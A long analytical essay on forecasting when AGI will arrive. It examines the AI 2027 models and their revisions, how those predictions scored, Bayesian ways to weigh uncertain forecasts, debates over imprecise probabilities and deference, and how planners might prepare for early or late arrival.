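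By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, including uncertainty about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The group now preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

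Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028. He had set the five-month doubling time partly by deferring to colleagues. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for one unusually strong model, implied about 3.5 months, which would have brought the date forward by about six months.

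The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasters, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods. Someone who expects automated coders around 2028 may pick inputs that give that date, even without calculating the result. The AI Futures Project itself raises the possibility of this bias, and discloses that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

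### How the scenario scored

*AI 2027* made many predictions that people could check long before 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario had something happening after six months and it took twelve, the pace was 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace of the quantitative predictions at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule. A note in July raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it combined them.

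The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The scenario correctly predicted that AI agents would start to transform programming while agents for everyday errands struggled to attract users.

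This is a respectable record for such a detailed story, even though its authors did the grading. The record offers much less support for the models used to forecast the date.

Most of the predictions don't test the shape of the time-horizon curve. OpenAI's revenue, for example, could pass $18 billion whether horizons were doubling steadily or accelerating. Even the predictions about time horizons can't yet test the shape well. Starting from one hour, steady four-month doublings give a horizon of 4 hours after eight months and the accelerating curve gives 4.3, and METR's measurements are too uncertain to distinguish the two. The curves separate widely only later, when the answer becomes important. After two years they give 64 and about 415 hours, and after three years 512 and nearly 4 million.

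Mistakes in presentation made the forecast even harder to test. The group had publicised a graph of its forecast that no version of the model had produced. By early 2026, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. Progress was therefore either almost exactly on schedule or well behind, depending on which curve was treated as the prediction.

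The scenario's dates also didn't come from the models alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. When the scenario does well, it adds to Kokotajlo's track record, which also includes *What 2026 Looks Like*. A reader can then reasonably trust his judgement more without trusting the 10% any more.

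### The November 2026 revision

The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), moved the dates much further, to earlier years. The forecasts now focus on a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the update's authors thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

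The forecasters' biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, it had been one of the measures that were behind the scenario.

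Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their own model had produced a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026.

A forecaster who fully trusted the model would have doubted METR's estimate. If METR was five times as likely to report such a figure when it was true as when it was false, the report would raise the chance that it was true from 4% to only about 17%. The group changed its view by much more than that, which suggests that it had limited confidence in its model, although it also had other evidence. To make a new forecast, it kept only the model's runs in which AI was multiplying progress by about 1.7 in November. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

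These runs were very unlikely under the model three months earlier, so they may share whatever fault made the model wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the inputs and the structure but reached no firm conclusion.

The new input is also harder to check than the ones it overrode. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. With the same 80% share, AI would be multiplying progress by only about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range. Anyone can change the model's settings on the group's website, but only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence that would help a reader choose between 1.2 and 1.7.

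## How much weight a thinly evidenced forecast deserves

People who hear a forecast of AGI can rarely inspect all the evidence behind it. METR's redacted estimate is an extreme case, but anyone who hears a date from a researcher or a company head must also decide how far to change their own view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is a good place to start.

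### What a forecaster's word is worth

Imagine a listener who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. A forecaster tells her that it will. She thinks forecasters like him make this prediction 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Under Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the prediction if true / chance of the prediction if false).

Multiplying her old odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio of 1.5 gives new odds of 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. The table shows how other testimony from equally reliable forecasters would change her probability.

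| What she hears | Her new probability |
|---|---|
| One forecaster predicts AGI by 2035 | 14% |
| Ten predict it, each from separate evidence | 86.5% |
| Ten predict it, but nine copied the first | 14% |
| Ten predict it, using three separate sources between them | 27% |
| Six predict it and four predict the opposite, all from separate evidence | 20% |
| The same six, because nobody reports the other four | 56% |

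The number of forecasters matters much less than how many of them reached their forecasts independently. People who forecast AI often share sources, so ten published dates may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

The listener also has to guess the 60% and the 40%, since no forecast of AGI has reached its target date. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody can forecast AGI, and that forecasters would then predict it half the time whether or not it is coming. If one forecaster is guessing, all of them are, so ten separate predictions raise her estimate that AGI is coming to only 42%.

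How far a forecast should move a reader depends on who makes it. Suppose she thinks early AGI has a 10% chance. If she guesses that a company head would predict it 90% of the time when it is coming and 80% of the time when it isn't, his prediction should raise her estimate only to 11%. If she guesses that a well-known sceptic would predict it 30% of the time when it is coming and 5% of the time when it isn't, his prediction should raise her estimate from 10% to 40%.

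### Pulling a rough estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to numerical estimates in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In one of his examples, a new restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. The older one is the better bet despite its lower average.

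The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each equal to the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, and the older one scores 4.70.

A forecast of AGI has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky's general version uses the likely size of the errors instead:

new estimate = (prior / s² + forecast / e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

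Here s measures how unsure the listener was beforehand, and e measures how far off the forecast is likely to be. Suppose a listener expected AGI in 40 years, give or take 20, and then sees a model that gives 10 years. If the model is typically off by 10 years, she should move to 16 years. If it is typically off by 20, she should move to 25, and if by 40, only to 34. The formula assumes bell curves, which fit arrival dates only crudely, but it shows why a listener needs to know a model's likely error as well as its forecast.

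In GiveWell's version, if the error in a claim is as large as the claim, then beyond a certain size, larger claims change the listener's estimate less. If the prior is 0 and s is 1, a claim of 10 raises her estimate to 0.10, while a claim of 100 raises it to only 0.01. This helps protect her against people who invent enormous stakes, but it depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve puts the chance of a result at least ten standard deviations from the average at about 1 in 10²³, so a listener who uses one has almost ruled out anything unprecedented before hearing the evidence.

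Karnofsky concedes that the prior is hard to choose. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or a hundred, and he believes its rankings changed dramatically when it switched to a smaller number. Davidson's formula gave a probability of AGI anywhere from 0.5% to 20% for the same 16 years, depending on the first-trial probability. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises the use of such adjustments to fix rough estimates. Representing a forecast's unreliability as e in a formula doesn't help a listener who can't say how unreliable the forecast is.

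Even so, the adjustment corrects a real bias, which decision theorists call the *optimiser's curse*. The most impressive of many rough estimates usually errs in the impressive direction. Suppose ten teams forecast a milestone that is really 20 years away, and their errors are unbiased and typically five years. The earliest forecast, which is probably the one that makes the news, will be about 12 years on average.

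### Whether to use a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think that some probabilities deserve no weight in public policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) makes this case about the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

On one account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or her own judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no such reference class or theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by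 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

A good track record wouldn't show which forecaster to believe about a very rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never forecasts below 1%. He would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take about a trillion predictions from each forecaster to be confident from Brier scores that he was the worse one.

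They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that "experts say 10%" isn't one if the experts can't explain the 10%. They don't object to companies or individuals using such forecasts.

Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events the same year, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. If a team of engineers thinks people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, a space agency will want to know whether "unlikely" means 5% or 25%. Refusing to give a number only makes the engineers harder to understand. He adds that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the 50% can ask.

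Alexander's best evidence is Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give an event a 17% chance, a trader will do better over time by using 17% than by using 38% or a random number. But the trader has reason to use 17% because Samotsvety has a record on similar questions, and forecasters of AI extinction have no such record. Alexander shows that it makes sense for a forecaster to state a probability, but not that a listener should adopt it.

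The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with putting probabilities on unique events. They object to the quality of these particular forecasts. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on them. "AGI by 2035" falls between these two kinds of forecast. Its probability isn't tiny, so their calculation about rare events doesn't apply, but nobody has a record of predicting anything much like it.

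Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations also depend on a forecast. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader replied that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. That seems right, and requiring both is stricter than what either side had proposed alone.

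### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Alexander writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. For dates, this rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the future. If the choices are "AGI by 2035" and "later or never", each gets 50%. If "later" and "never" are separate choices, AGI by 2035 gets 33%. Some people conclude that a person with very little evidence shouldn't have a single probability.

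Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, thinks people should hold imprecise credences about AGI, meaning ranges of probability instead of single numbers, and that the ranges should widen as the mechanisms become less familiar and feedback scarcer. People can be confident that a sandwich won't kill them because they understand roughly how food affects the body and have eaten thousands of sandwiches, but nobody has comparable experience with machines more intelligent than people.

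A forecaster can give a wide spread of dates without having an imprecise credence. Toby Ord, for example, thinks transformative AI could take anything from 3 to 100 years, but he still gives a single median, 2038. DiGiovanni objects to the single median. If a forecaster hesitates between 40 and 50 for some number in a model and can't find a reason to prefer either, DiGiovanni would have her keep both, and everything between them. He still limits the range, and trusts his own sense that 2060 is too late for a median because it comes from a lot of reading and some cautious projections.

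Eli Lifland, who helped build the *AI 2027* models, agrees that nobody can estimate their inputs precisely. But he thinks the models are worth publishing because they give people a framework for thinking about timelines and make the forecasters' reasons clearer than a vague justification would. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters have done reasonably well at predicting less and less familiar events, and that DiGiovanni seemed to object to medians for anything unprecedented. DiGiovanni answered that he draws no sharp line, and that good records in some fields don't show how precise anyone can be about AGI.

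In his reply, Lifland gives a reason to publish a model but not to believe its median. He could answer most of the objection by publishing the same model with ranges for its inputs and reporting how much the result changes.

A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a listener puts the probability of AGI by 2035 between 6% and 20%, then hears a forecast that should multiply her odds by between 1 and 3. Her new range is 6% to 43%. The table applies this range to three hypothetical measures, each of which is worth its cost only if the probability is higher than the cost divided by the benefit.

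| Measure | Cost | Benefit if AGI arrives by 2035 | Worth it above | Verdict at 6% to 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a small team to track AI progress | $1 million | $50 million | 2% | Yes |
| Retrain workers before their jobs change | $4 million | $20 million | 20% | Unclear |
| Close a profitable business early | $30 million | $60 million | 50% | No |

She needs a more precise probability only for the retraining programme. The range doesn't help her decide whether to fund it, but she still has to choose. People who prefer single probabilities can fairly point out that if she turns it down to save money, she is acting as if the chance were below 20%. DiGiovanni can answer that making the decision doesn't give her any more evidence.

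### Who has to prove what

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims of imminent AGI must meet a standard of evidence before anyone acts on them, and that they don't meet it. The post uses "evidence" to mean studies that have survived scrutiny and replication.

The post makes three complaints. Stories persuade people without showing that the world works as the stories describe. Forecasting models can support almost any conclusion, much as politicians can argue for or against a railway by adjusting its projected passenger numbers. People also use evidence about one thing, such as short programming tasks that a computer can mark, to support claims about another, such as all human work. AI's mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 only partly answer the third complaint, because computers can check proofs too.

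A commenter objected that arguments about AGI carry no special burden of proof. In his view, a government that does nothing about AI has also made a decision, usually without rigorous studies to support it. He compared a stock that will return 1% to 2% with one that will return 0% to 10%. An investor knows more about the first stock's return, but that doesn't make it the better investment. The author replied that without some minimum standard of evidence, people could demand action on any belief by calling weak support "limited evidence", as creationists do.

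Both have a point, and Bayes' rule helps to separate them. A burden of proof is a low prior, and how low depends on the claim. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) tried to work out how large the burden should be. He suggested that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look unlikely, such as the millions of start-ups that never became Google.

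For transformative AI, one such comparison is Davidson's prior, which gave AGI a 13% chance by 2060. Karnofsky's figure for transformative AI was about 50%. To get from 13% to 50%, he needs evidence about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, which is a real burden but not an enormous one. Similarly, a sceptic who wants to lower the prior's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to 1% needs evidence almost nine times as likely if AGI isn't coming by then as if it is. Sixty years without AGI don't provide that evidence, because the prior already takes them into account.

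Karnofsky's larger claim needs much stronger evidence. He gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. His prior was only about 1 in 1,000, even after allowing for how early people may be in the history of civilisation. Raising that to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176. He thought other unusual features of the present supplied part of this evidence, such as the world economy having grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history.

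People who start from a different prior will face a different burden of proof, so this argument doesn't force a committed sceptic to agree. It does rule out treating "no AGI soon" as a neutral position that needs no defence. The forum post's standard makes more sense for drastic and expensive policies than for beliefs. The post supports general preparation for unexpected crises, which Finland already practises as *huoltovarmuus*, and would include AI threats in it.

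### Whom to defer to

People who can't weigh the evidence themselves may prefer to rely on someone with a good track record. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly move anyone.

He gives four reasons for deferring to someone. The person may have a good record in exactly the field in question. They may belong to a profession that selects for being right, as mathematics does. They may repeatedly make arguments that the listener can see are correct. Or they may be much more intelligent than the listener, and honest. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these criteria on AI, mainly because they have underestimated its progress so often. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus supported him, reporting that many skilled forecasters there knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI might be transformative.

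Another commenter answered that nobody passes the first test, because the effects of AI depend on research, regulation, investment and how firms adopt it, and no one has a proven record in all of these. If no group is clearly expert, there is less reason to trust anyone's judgement, including the listener's own. The commenter also thought Larsen was partly using his own views about AI to decide whose views to trust. Larsen agreed, but said that judging the quality of people's arguments is a legitimate way to decide whether to defer to them.

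The commenter asked how far the superforecasters' mistakes should shift a listener, but nobody in the exchange calculated it. Suppose superforecasters gave AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and AI experts gave it 40%. A listener who trusted both groups equally would say 25%. The experts predicted AI test scores better in the 2022 tournament. If that counts as 3 to 1 in their favour, which is about right if the tests all measured the same thing, her estimate rises to 32.5%. At 65 to 1, which assumes that the tests were independent, it rises to 39.5%. The more cautious ratio supports paying more attention to the experts but not ignoring the superforecasters. Both ratios assume that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting AGI.

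In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone deserved trust on extinction, it was the superforecasters, because past research had found that specialists forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The tournament results published in 2025 weaken that argument for forecasts of AI's abilities, but they don't reverse it for extinction, since accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk.

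Larsen's best argument is that if everyone adjusts their forecast towards everyone else's, fewer people produce new ideas and the group may follow a few early forecasters. The testimony calculation supports this, because a forecaster who defers to others has partly copied them. One remedy is for forecasters to publish both the forecast they reached alone and the one they hold after hearing everyone else's. Readers could then combine the forecasts reached alone without counting the same evidence several times.

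### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay, accepts that the disagreement will last and asks how to plan for it. It argues that no one should be confident in a narrow range of dates when so many informed people disagree, since any of them may be seeing things more clearly. Most of them are also unsure of their own forecasts. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates, every forecast had at least 50 years between its 10% and 90% dates.

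A single date doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution at the time gave a 28% chance of AI matching top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. On those figures, a planner who used only the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved towards earlier dates, which is a reason for his readers to give the next few years more weight. But much of the change comes from one estimate that outsiders can't check, so it isn't a reason to stop planning for later arrival.

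Ord describes two mistakes that officials make when they hear that the date is uncertain. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until it is too late to do much.

He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people are least ready for it. But he worries that AI safety specialists have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it. Training researchers, founding a field or writing a book can take years to have an effect, and such work may be extremely valuable if AI comes late. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect and gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time,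 so the book will probably be in time.

A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay disagreed, arguing that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage because it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's and because the risk is greater if AI arrives soon. Ord's probability of AI arriving within five years is 20%, so to be worth as much as work that helps only if AI arrives later, work that helps only in those five years has to be four times as useful (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, so for him any advantage is enough. He and Ord have different milestones in mind, but much of their disagreement about what to do comes from how soon they expect AI to arrive.

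With either calculation, a community can sensibly divide its effort even if most of its members favour one date, because the first few people to prepare for a neglected possibility usually achieve more than the next hundred.

### Scenarios and triggers

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready.

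The report also recommends choosing *triggers* in advance, meaning observable events that would make officials revisit their plans. Examples include an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. An official who has written down a trigger will find it harder to explain the event away when it happens.

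A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose AI can do 100-hour projects when the first trigger goes off, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. AI will then be able to do 2,000-hour projects, or a year of work, after about 4.3 doublings, which is 17 months. A safety programme that takes three years to set up would have to start before the trigger to be ready by then. The second trigger has a different problem. As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, the best data on how much AI contributes to research belongs to the AI companies.

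They also want forecasts that show what a decision would change. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would make it 10% or 30%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If astronomers would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of a disastrous impact is close to zero, but a government that cancelled the deflection programme for that reason would raise that chance.

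Forecasts can change what happens. Gordon Moore said his prediction about computer chips became close to self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace. A widely believed early date for AGI might similarly attract money and researchers and so bring AGI closer.

This advice doesn't depend on any particular date, but readers should take the report's facts from the original sources. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the text, and Sarma and colleagues disclose that they corrected invented citations and other mistakes in the drafts. At least two errors remain. The report repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' AI predictions looked just like those of non-experts, although both men had accepted that this finding was mistaken. It also says the AI Impacts question about automating all labour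 requires economic deployment, when the question is only about feasibility. People make such mistakes too, and neither affects the advice.

The report treats the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computing models, which the report describes as independent methods. But it also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The agreement between the three methods therefore deserves more weight than a result from one method, but less than agreement between three fully independent methods would.

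### Acting on a model with known faults

Critics and defenders of the *AI 2027* models agree that the models had serious faults but disagree about what people should have done with the models. Lifland defends publishing them when he did, because he thinks a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and reached a similar conclusion about how plausible AGI by 2027 was.

Peter Johnson, who found some of the faults, objected that the assumption of accelerating growth largely determined the result, yet readers had to look in the supporting material to learn how much it mattered. He did not object to publication itself. Another critic worried that pages of figures would lead people to accept the forecast because it looked like serious research. Lifland accepted that the write-up could have made the assumption more prominent. A forecaster can usually fix this problem with little effort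 by stating the most important assumption beside the headline date and showing what the date would be without it.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that people should hesitate more over an action when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it, even if the estimated probability is the same. This can be reconciled with Alexander's point that 50% means 50% however much someone knows, if waiting could improve the reasoning. A forecaster may find a bug in her model next month, whereas nobody learns more about a fair coin by waiting. Hesitation is therefore most useful before a step that is hard to reverse, and least useful when delay does as much damage as a mistake.

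A student with three years left of her doctorate in mid-2025 might have left to do something with a quicker effect, because the original time-horizon model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, about a year before she would finish. The corrections moved the median to November 2029, more than a year after she would finish, so she might have wished she had stayed. By November 2026 the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development, which would have made leaving look sensible again. She would have done better to look in 2025 for a choice she could accept under either date, such as a thesis topic that would be useful within a year or a leave of absence that let her return.
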